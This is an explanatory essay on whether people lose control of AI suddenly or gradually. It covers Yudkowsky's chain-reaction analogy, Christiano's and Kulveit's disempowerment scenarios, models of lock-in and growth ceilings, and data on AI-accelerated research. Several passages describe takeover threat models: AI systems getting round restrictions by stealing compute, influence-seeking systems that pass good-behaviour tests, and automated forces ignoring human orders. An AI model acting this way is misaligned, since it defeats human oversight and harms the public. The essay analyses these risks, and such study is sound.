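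Yudkowsky also sees a danger in AI that uranium does not have. An AI system that pursues a goal may treat a restriction as an obstacle and look for a way around it, for example by stealing poorly defended computing power, whereas a pile of uranium bricks won't push out a cadmium rod that somebody has inserted. In the earlier model of a limited response, the process could then lower U, the most that people can remove, as it grows. This would depend on the system's goals, and Yudkowsky says a fast intelligence explosion could turn out well if the system's goals were good.

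People may not see the threshold coming. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans with chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same parts. The main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger, and they evolved to that size gradually. Yet chimpanzees have done nothing comparable to going to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows which change made the difference, so nobody can tell how far a current AI system is from a similar threshold. They conclude that people should act early, because there may be very little time left once AI is slightly better than people at everything.

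The comparison supports the claim that a modest change in ability can have enormous effects. It is much weaker evidence for a self-sustaining reaction, because our ancestors did not design their own brains. Yudkowsky argues that if humans achieved so much without being able to redesign their brains, a system that can redesign itself should improve much faster. But this assumes that redesign would produce large gains. He also warns in *New report* against treating the growth of hominid brains as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with size. In his view, that growth shows that larger brains increasingly helped their owners survive and reproduce, presumably because of better wiring.

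It is also unclear whether AI has a similar threshold ahead of it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning, so the steps that transformed human life may not do the same for AI. Models have also already grown by far more than a factor of four. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say the advances so far have not been enough. They think another missing piece, such as long-term memory, could still matter, but this is a guess about where a threshold might be.

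### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy, and that he uses the pile only as a simple example before turning to a more complicated process. Fermi could count neutrons and calculate how they would behave, but no one has a comparable equation or a measured multiplication factor for intelligence. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to predict the threshold as precisely as Fermi had, but he hoped people could at least work out whether one exists.

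The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength has risen roughly linearly on the usual rating scale. That scale is logarithmic, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. The same progress gives r = 0 when measured by rating and r = 1 when measured by odds. Some changes of scale matter less. If r = 1.2 for a measure A, then r = 1.1 for A², which is still above one. But an estimate of r means little unless people know which quantity it describes, and a quantity such as computational efficiency can grow a great deal without an AI system becoming good at everything.

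The number one also marks a different boundary in each case. In a pile, it separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows. In the growth equation, growth continues on both sides of r = 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below one and less time when r is above it. AI progress with r = 0.8 would still continue without limit in the equation and could eventually pass a fixed control threshold, while progress with r = 1.2 might level off before reaching such a threshold.

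The pile's factor also stayed about the same while its neutrons multiplied 16,000-fold. Nobody knows whether r would stay the same over a comparable rise in AI capability, since ideas might suddenly become harder to find, or a new method might make them easier to find. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Such measurements are still evidence, but people can't extrapolate from them as safely as Fermi did from his count.

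Yudkowsky and Soares find this ignorance alarming. Even good physicists can be surprised. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb was three times as powerful as expected because its designers had wrongly thought that one form of lithium was inert. Yudkowsky and Soares compare waiting for scientists to agree on the threshold to continuing to add uranium bricks because nobody knows exactly how many are too many. That is a good reason for caution when the stakes are high. But the physicists had evidence that neutrons could sustain a chain reaction, whereas not knowing the gain in AI research doesn't make it more likely to be above one.

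Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast, self-sustaining process is fairly likely, but they do not rest their case on it. They think slow progress would also be enough if AI systems eventually surpassed people at predicting and steering the world.

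## The case that control is lost gradually

People could also lose control of AI without any explosion, by handing over a little more work each year until they can no longer take it back. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people usually start developing a technology for some short-term purpose, but that the development then tends to gather momentum and go beyond what they wanted. He thought people were free to take the first step but had much less freedom over the steps that follow. He concluded that they should give warnings more weight than hopeful forecasts.

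In a 1969 article on the German chemical industry, the historian Thomas Hughes studied where this momentum comes from. Chemists and engineers had learned to make ammonia from hydrogen under high pressure. After the First World War they looked for other uses for their skills and plants, and eventually made petrol from coal. By the early 1930s their company, IG Farben, had invested heavily in this fuel, which cost far more than imported petrol. In 1933 it signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price for the fuel. Hughes thought the company's commitment to the technology helped draw it towards the regime.

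In later work, Hughes argued that society has the most influence on a technological system while it is young. Once it matures, factories, careers, laws and habits depend on it, and it shapes society more than society shapes it. But he thought mature systems could still be changed, as when the American car industry moved away from large, fuel-inefficient cars after the oil crisis of the 1970s. His history therefore supports the claim that control gets harder, but not that it becomes impossible.

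### How a choice locks itself in

The economist W. Brian Arthur described a simple mechanism for this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the users prefer A and half prefer B, but a technology also benefits each user more when more people have already chosen it, for example because more people know how to repair it.

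Suppose users value their favourite at 10 more than the alternative, and each earlier user of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Someone who prefers B gets 10 + 0.5n_B from B and 0.5n_A from A, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier users. This person chooses A if

0.5(n_A − n_B) > 10

which means that A leads by more than 20 users. From then on everyone chooses A, including those who prefer B, and each new user adds to the lead.

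Until then, the lead rises or falls by one at random with each new user. One side always gets 21 ahead eventually, after 441 users on average, and which side does so is random. When A leads by 10, B still wins 26% of the time.

Undoing A's lead soon becomes expensive. Suppose a government pays every new user to choose B until A's lead is back down to 20. When the lead is L, the government has to pay 0.5L per user on average. It pays about 2,400 in total if it starts when A is 100 ahead and about 9,900 if it starts at 200, so letting the lead double makes the total about four times as large.

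Nobody in the model makes a mistake, but they may all end up with the worse technology, for example if B would have improved faster with more users. Arthur thought this might have happened with the light-water nuclear reactor, which got an early lead in the United States because the Navy used it in submarines. Other economists, including Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, have disputed how often inferior technologies win.

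Lock-in also depends on the benefit of having other users continuing to grow. If that benefit stops growing once a technology has 15 users, it never exceeds 7.5, and people who prefer B keep choosing B. For AI, option A might be letting machines make decisions and option B keeping people in charge. Lock-in to A would then depend on whether the advantage of doing what everyone else does ever outweighs the value people place on staying in charge.

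### Christiano's slow and sudden failures

*What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a failure with a slow part and a sudden part. The slow part comes from pursuing proxies, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime, or more wealth on paper instead of more real control over resources. Machine learning can try an enormous number of strategies for improving a metric, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure.

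In Christiano's story, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money affects the world. For a while people notice such problems and fix the proxies. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them, so they automate the fixes too, and again judge the results by something easy to measure. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Many people really are getting richer, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong.

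The sudden part requires AI systems that try to gain influence. Training selects systems that score well, and scoring well helps a system that seeks influence, because people give successful systems more responsibility. Tests for good behaviour may not remove such systems, since passing the tests also helps them gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce them, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. One reason for hope is that developers improve systems gradually, so a system may learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for seeking influence to be a useful strategy.

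At first these systems make themselves useful, and people contain the occasional failure. But as people automate more, they eventually could not recover if many automated systems failed together. The systems that seek influence then have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few failures, which push other systems into conditions they weren't trained for, and more of them fail. Dealing well with small failures may even leave people less prepared, because they never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more.

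Control could also end without any visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, and then that the systems they need for a response ignore them too. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they could not simply take it back, because they would have no other way of getting it done and the workers could stop them from trying.

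One reader objected that the post obscures the role of force. If the only armies that matter by then are robotic, AI systems could seize power and even a united humanity could not fight back. Slow delegation would then end much like a sudden takeover. Christiano does not treat the two as fully separate. If AI progress is fast enough, he expects the same problems to occur inside a single AI laboratory instead of across the world.

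### Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions

Kasirzadeh divides the decisive and accumulative paths to catastrophe into the same stages. A disturbance starts, spreads through connected systems, grows as its effects reinforce each other, and finally shifts the whole system into a different state. On the decisive path, the disturbance is a single superintelligent system that uses its computing power to get more, and nothing counteracts its growth. On the accumulative path, many separate AI systems each disturb a few parts of the economy, politics or the military.

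Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into two blocs, one led by America and the other centred on China. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make it hard for people to agree on basic facts, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break in through household devices.

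People live with all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

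Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but the world economy recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a connected world could not recover. The trigger in her scenario is also severe, since blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

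Her argument is more convincing about repair. Each disruption uses up some of the trust, money and attention that people need to deal with the next one. Response capacity would then fall as the harm grew, and the control threshold would fall with it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that requires neither a cyberattack nor an AI system that seeks power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It considers it more important that these systems cannot function without people. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn and spend most of the money, so companies mostly make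 what people want.

If AI systems become better and cheaper workers, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. People earn less, so companies have less reason to produce what people want. The shift away from human workers can begin before AI systems are ready to replace them, because firms and workers who expect automation invest less in training. That leaves fewer skilled people and makes automation more attractive.

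Governments need citizens too, to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in the army and police. Police officers may refuse to act against a crowd that includes people like them. Governments funded by oil already depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. A government with income from AI companies and an automated police force could also ignore its citizens, and a revolution would have little chance of succeeding.

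Ideas have needed people to spread them, which has limited how harmful they can become. Communities that adopt very destructive ideas tend to fail, and the ideas disappear with them. AI systems could spread such ideas without depending on the people harmed. A mild early case is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and newspapers published its conversations, which ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour, even in other companies' models.

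Economies, cultures and states might still keep each other in check, for example if governments taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on the state for their living when it no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and so make further automation easier.

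Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in an economy that mostly serves other purposes. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to extinction. Competition alone makes relative disempowerment fairly plausible, but absolute disempowerment also requires that owners and governments fail to protect people's basic needs, which is the point most critics dispute.

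### Where the threshold would be

Arthur's model sets a number for how much a preference is worth, so anyone can calculate the threshold. None of the AI arguments includes such a number. Christiano says that in the slow part of his story, there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. The sudden part has a clearer threshold, the point at which people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A hospital could test a small part of its ability to recover by working without its AI systems for a day, but that would not show how it would manage if its suppliers, its bank and the phone network failed on the same day.

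Kasirzadeh leaves the values of her thresholds to other work. She suggests setting them from risk assessments, past trends and expert opinion, and revising them regularly. It remains an open question which early signs would give warning. Kulveit and colleagues also leave the question of where the thresholds lie to future research. To detect disempowerment, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws.

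Other figures might be falsely reassuring. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. Anyone who judged automation by wages would approve of it until shortly before the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' own measures are also proxies. If the law required a person to approve every major decision, the share of these decisions officially made by humans could stay at 100% even if people approved whatever the AI recommended.

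These arguments are also hard to prove wrong without a specified threshold, because years of successful delegation would fit equally well with the view that delegation is safe and the view that the threshold is a little further on.

### Owners, voters and truthful advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the companies. The money that used to pay workers would go to shareholders, and AI advisers could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Power would then be concentrated among a few people, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. Other critics add that voters and shareholders would keep their legal powers and use them if they saw they were about to lose control.

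Jan Kulveit replied that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so people would rely on the state even more than they do now. One of his co-authors compared this to living on a pension. People who can still work will probably get by if they lose their savings, but pensioners who lose their pension may starve. Kulveit also doubts that people who hold power in law will keep it in practice. For example, Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has very little say over how it is used.

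Another reader pointed out that British kings lost much of their power in open conflict. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. Later kings gave up most of what remained peacefully, but they knew what had happened to Charles and James. The example therefore shows that formal power can become empty, though force was a large part of the reason.

The critics' case is strongest for the owners of AI companies, who seem to have little reason to let themselves lose power. For everyone else, it matters less whether AI systems or a few powerful owners are in charge, since people with no influence over those owners have lost control in much the same way.

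The critique also argues that a slow loss of control gives people time to notice. A few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies. If they have truthful AI systems, they can ask whether they will lose power on their present course, and they have strong reason to cooperate if the answer is yes. Delegation isn't necessarily bad either, since an AI system with the same goals as people might make better decisions than they do. By the definition used here, people lose control only if they can't take back the decisions they delegated.

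Kulveit answered that AI systems would probably serve institutions, not the people nominally in charge of them. He thinks presidents and chief executives already serve their organisations as much as they direct them. In an example from the same exchange, two groups compete. Group A tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same but requires that its people stay in charge. Group A wins, but its people are no longer in charge.

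How much this matters depends on how much faster the condition lets A grow than B. If A outgrows B by 10% a month, A is ten times as powerful as B after about two years. At 1% a month, this takes about 19 years, which leaves far more time for an agreement. Critics also doubt that the members of A would give an instruction that takes away their own power.

People may not want to hear the truth, however. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the best case for the view it criticises, and describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Most people in this world choose AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful systems are available, but the people who want them are also more cautious about using AI, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. The critic found this case more convincing than expected, but still estimates that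 everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One of Kulveit's co-authors says that giving every person a perfectly loyal AI adviser might not be enough, because the advisers would still have to solve collective problems such as arms races. Two rival states with brilliant AI diplomats might soon agree to disarm. But each diplomat might try to commit its side first and force the other to give in, or a weaker state might refuse any deal for fear of a hidden trap. The co-author is unsure which is more likely and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

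## The case that growth slows and control keeps up

Both the sudden and the gradual loss of control require AI, or people's reliance on it, to keep growing until people can no longer respond. Those who expect people to stay in control doubt this will happen. They point out that growth levels off, research gets harder to speed up, businesses adopt new technology slowly, and societies usually learn to deal with the harm it causes.

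### Growth with a ceiling

An epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect, and a new product runs out of customers. Growth of this kind follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first but then bends and flattens. Adding a ceiling K to the earlier model of a limited response gives

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K) − U

As before, x is the size of the process, a is its growth rate per unit when it is small, and U is the most that people can remove in a month. The factor 1 − x/K is close to one while the process is small and falls to zero when x reaches the ceiling, K.

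The process grows fastest at half its ceiling, where it adds aK/4 a month. If people can remove more than that, they can shrink it from any size. They therefore win at every size if

K < 4U/a

In the earlier example, the process doubled every four months and people could remove 10 units a month, so the ceiling K has to be below about 231 units. If K is 200, the process never adds more than 8.7 units a month. People can then eliminate it even if they do nothing until it reaches 200 units, although eliminating it takes almost six years.

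If K is above 231, there is a control threshold again, at

x = (K/2)(1 − √(1 − 4U/(aK)))

The threshold is 58 units without a ceiling. It rises to 78 with a ceiling of 300, but only to 62 with a ceiling of 1,000. A ceiling therefore guarantees control only if it is less than two doublings above the original threshold, and a much higher ceiling barely raises the threshold.

Even a high ceiling, however, makes recovery easier than having no ceiling. If a process with a ceiling of 300 units escapes control and people keep removing 10 units a month, it settles at 222 units. They can bring it back to zero by raising their capacity to a little over 13 units a month. With a ceiling of 1,000, they need more than 43 a month, and with no ceiling, no fixed capacity is enough at every size. This assumes that the process hasn't damaged people's ability to respond.

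The ceiling, K, is hard to estimate from early measurements. At 20 units, the growth rate is 10% lower than it would be without a ceiling if K is 200, and 2% lower if K is 1,000. Noisy data could easily hide either difference. Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), says much depends on whether there is a limit to what AI systems can do without human help and imagination.

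In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the ceiling on ability is often low. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, which computers play far better than people do. For example, they doubt that AI will do much better than trained teams of people at predicting elections, because some of the error in such forecasts can't be removed. They may be right about individual tasks, but a ceiling on ability doesn't limit how many copies of a system can run or how fast they work. A company could still run a million copies of a system that is only as good as a person.

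### Friction in AI research

Growth may also slow well before it reaches any ceiling. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues this in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026). He accepts that AI systems already help to build their successors, but says an intelligence explosion requires a loop that runs without people, produces bigger improvements each time and doesn't lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

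One source of friction is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1 to 3% of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at other things. A lower error on a test doesn't always make a model more useful. Goodhart's law, which makes AI harder to control, may therefore also make it harder to improve.

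Adding more agents also helps less and less. A researcher may get a lot of extra work done with three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If people make a fraction p of a job s times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, the whole job goes

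1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI takes over 95% of AI research and does it ten times as fast as people did. Research as a whole then goes 6.9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could make it only 20 times as fast. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the remaining 5% might be taste, creativity or bureaucracy. People also decide how to divide up the computing power, and Lambert doubts that they will leave AI systems alone with billions of dollars' worth of it.

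Software development offers some support for this view. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release new software only moderately faster. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may have similar ideas.

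Linear growth would be much easier to control. If a process adds the same amount every month whatever its size, people can eliminate it at any size as long as they can remove more each month than it adds. If they can't yet, they can catch up by adding a fixed amount of capacity every month.

Amdahl's law limits how many times faster research can go, but it doesn't make progress linear. A 20-fold speed-up would still cut a doubling time of four months to about six days. The limit also rises if AI takes over more of the work, reaching 100-fold when only 1% is left for people. Lambert's argument that progress will become roughly linear therefore depends on the work getting harder, and his evidence that it will comes largely from his own experience of training models. He also says that AI research has "a very high ceiling" and expects socially destabilising changes within a few years, so he isn't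 predicting that AI will stay easy to manage.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, even if AI progress is rapid. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant.

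They divide the path from a new method to its effects into stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations change how they work. The last stage can take decades, as it did with electric motors. Factories gained little from the motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work to suit them.

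People may not use a technology even when they have access to it. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They think even self-improving AI would face such delays, because the delays come from laws, habits and institutions, which an AI can't remove by redesigning itself. Institutions would therefore have time and many opportunities to respond.

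The business scholar Amar Bhidé made a similar argument in Project Syndicate in 2024. In *The Boring Truth About AI*, he says that technologies from steam engines to mRNA vaccines developed through a "protracted, massively multiplayer game" that nobody could direct from the top. This history is a good reason to expect gradual change, but it is less reassuring about control, because nobody could stop such a technology from the top either.

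US figures show that businesses are adopting AI steadily but fairly slowly. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the Bureau, reports that 18% of firms had between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. That was about right, since Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the survey, gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025, 21.8% for late July 2026 and 24.6% for early October.

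After that, the results are harder to compare because the survey's wording changed. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", formerly known as AI, because of an executive order. The first two results with the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%.

The best version of the argument from slow adoption assumes that the harm from AI grows at the same rate as the share of firms using it, which doubles in about 21 months at the pace of the year to October. If people can remove 10 units of harm a month, the control threshold is then about 300 units, compared with 58 for a process that doubles every four months.

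But other measures give higher figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts adoption at 32% instead of 18% when it weights firms by their number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in another survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, though its data apparently come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. The Census question also counts a firm that used a chatbot once the same as a firm that lets AI run its customer service, so it measures how widely AI has spread but not how much control firms have handed over.

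Those who fear a gradual loss of control think adoption itself is the process that people need to keep in check. Slow adoption helps only if people use the extra time to decide what not to delegate.

Those who fear a sudden loss of control reply that AI companies can use their own systems without waiting for anyone else. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. However, Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. A system could also do damage during testing, before it has any customers.

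Much then depends on whether companies can develop advanced AI without using it in the outside world, a question raised by Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Technologik thinks companies need customers, both to pay for training and to provide data about what works. But it also notes that investors have so far funded losses in the hope of later profits. Even two more years of such funding could be long enough for a fast intelligence explosion.

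Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this reply. In a footnote, they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan now calls the human bottleneck in research "a good thing", because it lets people oversee the process, and says that full self-improvement could disrupt that oversight. He considers full self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Both sides see a danger in AI research without people, and they disagree mainly about how likely such research is and how much it could change the world outside the laboratory.

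### Defences and a failed forecast

People also get better at dealing with harms as they encounter them. Technologik expects more cyberattacks at first but better protection later, as happened with spam and with attacks that flood a website with traffic. It expects AI to also speed up safety work. In the earlier model, this is capacity that grows with the process. Spam is a favourable case, because each unwanted message does little damage and helps engineers improve the filters. Technologik also assumes that AI systems will follow instructions, whereas many on the other side of the debate fear systems that won't.

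Past forecasts of runaway catastrophe also give reason for doubt. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation in the journal *Science* that fitted estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The equation makes the population infinite in late 2026, and the paper dated "Doomsday" to Friday, 13 November. In the growth equation used for AI, the returns exponent r was about 2, so each doubling took about half as long as the one before.

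The forecast stayed roughly right for more than 20 years after the feedback behind it began to weaken. The annual growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2%, but the equation's figure for 1990 was still close, at 5.0 billion people compared with an actual 5.3 billion. For 2010 the equation gives 10.9 billion, but there were only 7 billion, and even in 2026 there are only about 8.3 billion.

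Population growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children. Women had about five on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. More children survived, more girls went to school, families moved to cities and contraception became easier to get. Some governments, above all China's, also forced people to have smaller families.

The food supply grew as well. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. There were serious famines, but nothing on that scale. India's wheat harvest had already begun to rise, from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new high-yield varieties. Plant breeders had started developing these varieties in Mexico in the 1940s, so this defence against famine took about two decades.

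The forecast is a good warning against extrapolating a curve because it has fitted well so far. It is weaker evidence that people will control AI in time. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, which gave families, governments and plant breeders decades to respond, whereas a new generation of AI systems may take months. Parents also tended to want fewer children as they became richer, but AI companies have more reason to build new systems as their existing ones become more useful. The alarm may also have helped prevent the disaster, because it encouraged governments to pay for family planning and agricultural research.

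A record of survival is also biased. No technology has wiped out humanity, but anyone alive to check the record would find this, however dangerous technology had been. The record is short, too. If each of 20 technologies had a 3% chance of causing extinction, people would still have a 54% chance of surviving them all.

This bias matters much less for disasters that leave plenty of survivors. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions would have been left to report it, so the absence of such a famine is real evidence against Ehrlich's forecast. Near misses are also informative, because people live to count them. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Counting only nuclear wars would leave out what such incidents suggest about the risk.

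## Is the feedback in AI research strong enough to sustain itself?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their work, so people who expect a runaway in AI research and people who expect it to slow down can now argue about data. These figures measure different things. AI may do most of the work without making research much faster, and even a large speedup might not be enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

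Suppose coding takes up 30% of researchers' time, and AI takes over 80% of the coding. The researchers save 24% of their time, so their work goes about 1.3 times as fast, even though they spend only a fifth as much time on coding. Now suppose AI makes research twice as fast and keeps it at that speed. If progress was exponential before, each doubling takes half as long, but doublings don't keep getting shorter. They keep getting shorter only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

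### How much of the work AI does

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

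In September Anthropic published an index of how far Claude has taken over the company's research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at this level, up from less than 1% in February, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

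Claude does best when somebody else has set a measurable goal. In one test, Anthropic asks it to speed up the code for training a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't show how much faster real training runs could get.

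Anthropic also had Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

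The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, which made the researcher's choice easier to improve on. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

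Other results are similarly mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that models generally do better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. It also cites a study of four attempts at autonomous research by AI, which found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

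### How much faster research goes

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's survey of technical workers, the estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

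Even an accurate figure for output per person would not show how much faster research goes, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. A team that writes code four times as fast may spend most of the time it saves waiting for experiments to finish.

METR's time horizon measures progress without relying on anyone's impressions. METR records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic says the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. But its three examples don't show the trend speeding up, because the horizon doubled about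 4.5 times in the first year and three times in the second.

The horizon also reflects everything that makes models better, including higher spending. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's 2026 update of its figures, predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Companies could raise that share quickly while it was small, but they can't keep doing so. If that rapid increase explains the faster trend, the trend is not evidence of feedback. METR's tasks are also too short to measure the newest models well.

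In the spring of 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up. Mythos Preview looked like a jump, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused the jump.

The evidence has since become stronger. METR spent months examining internal data at Anthropic and published its report on 5 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It thought that AI's help with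 research probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, though other causes had played a large role in late 2025.

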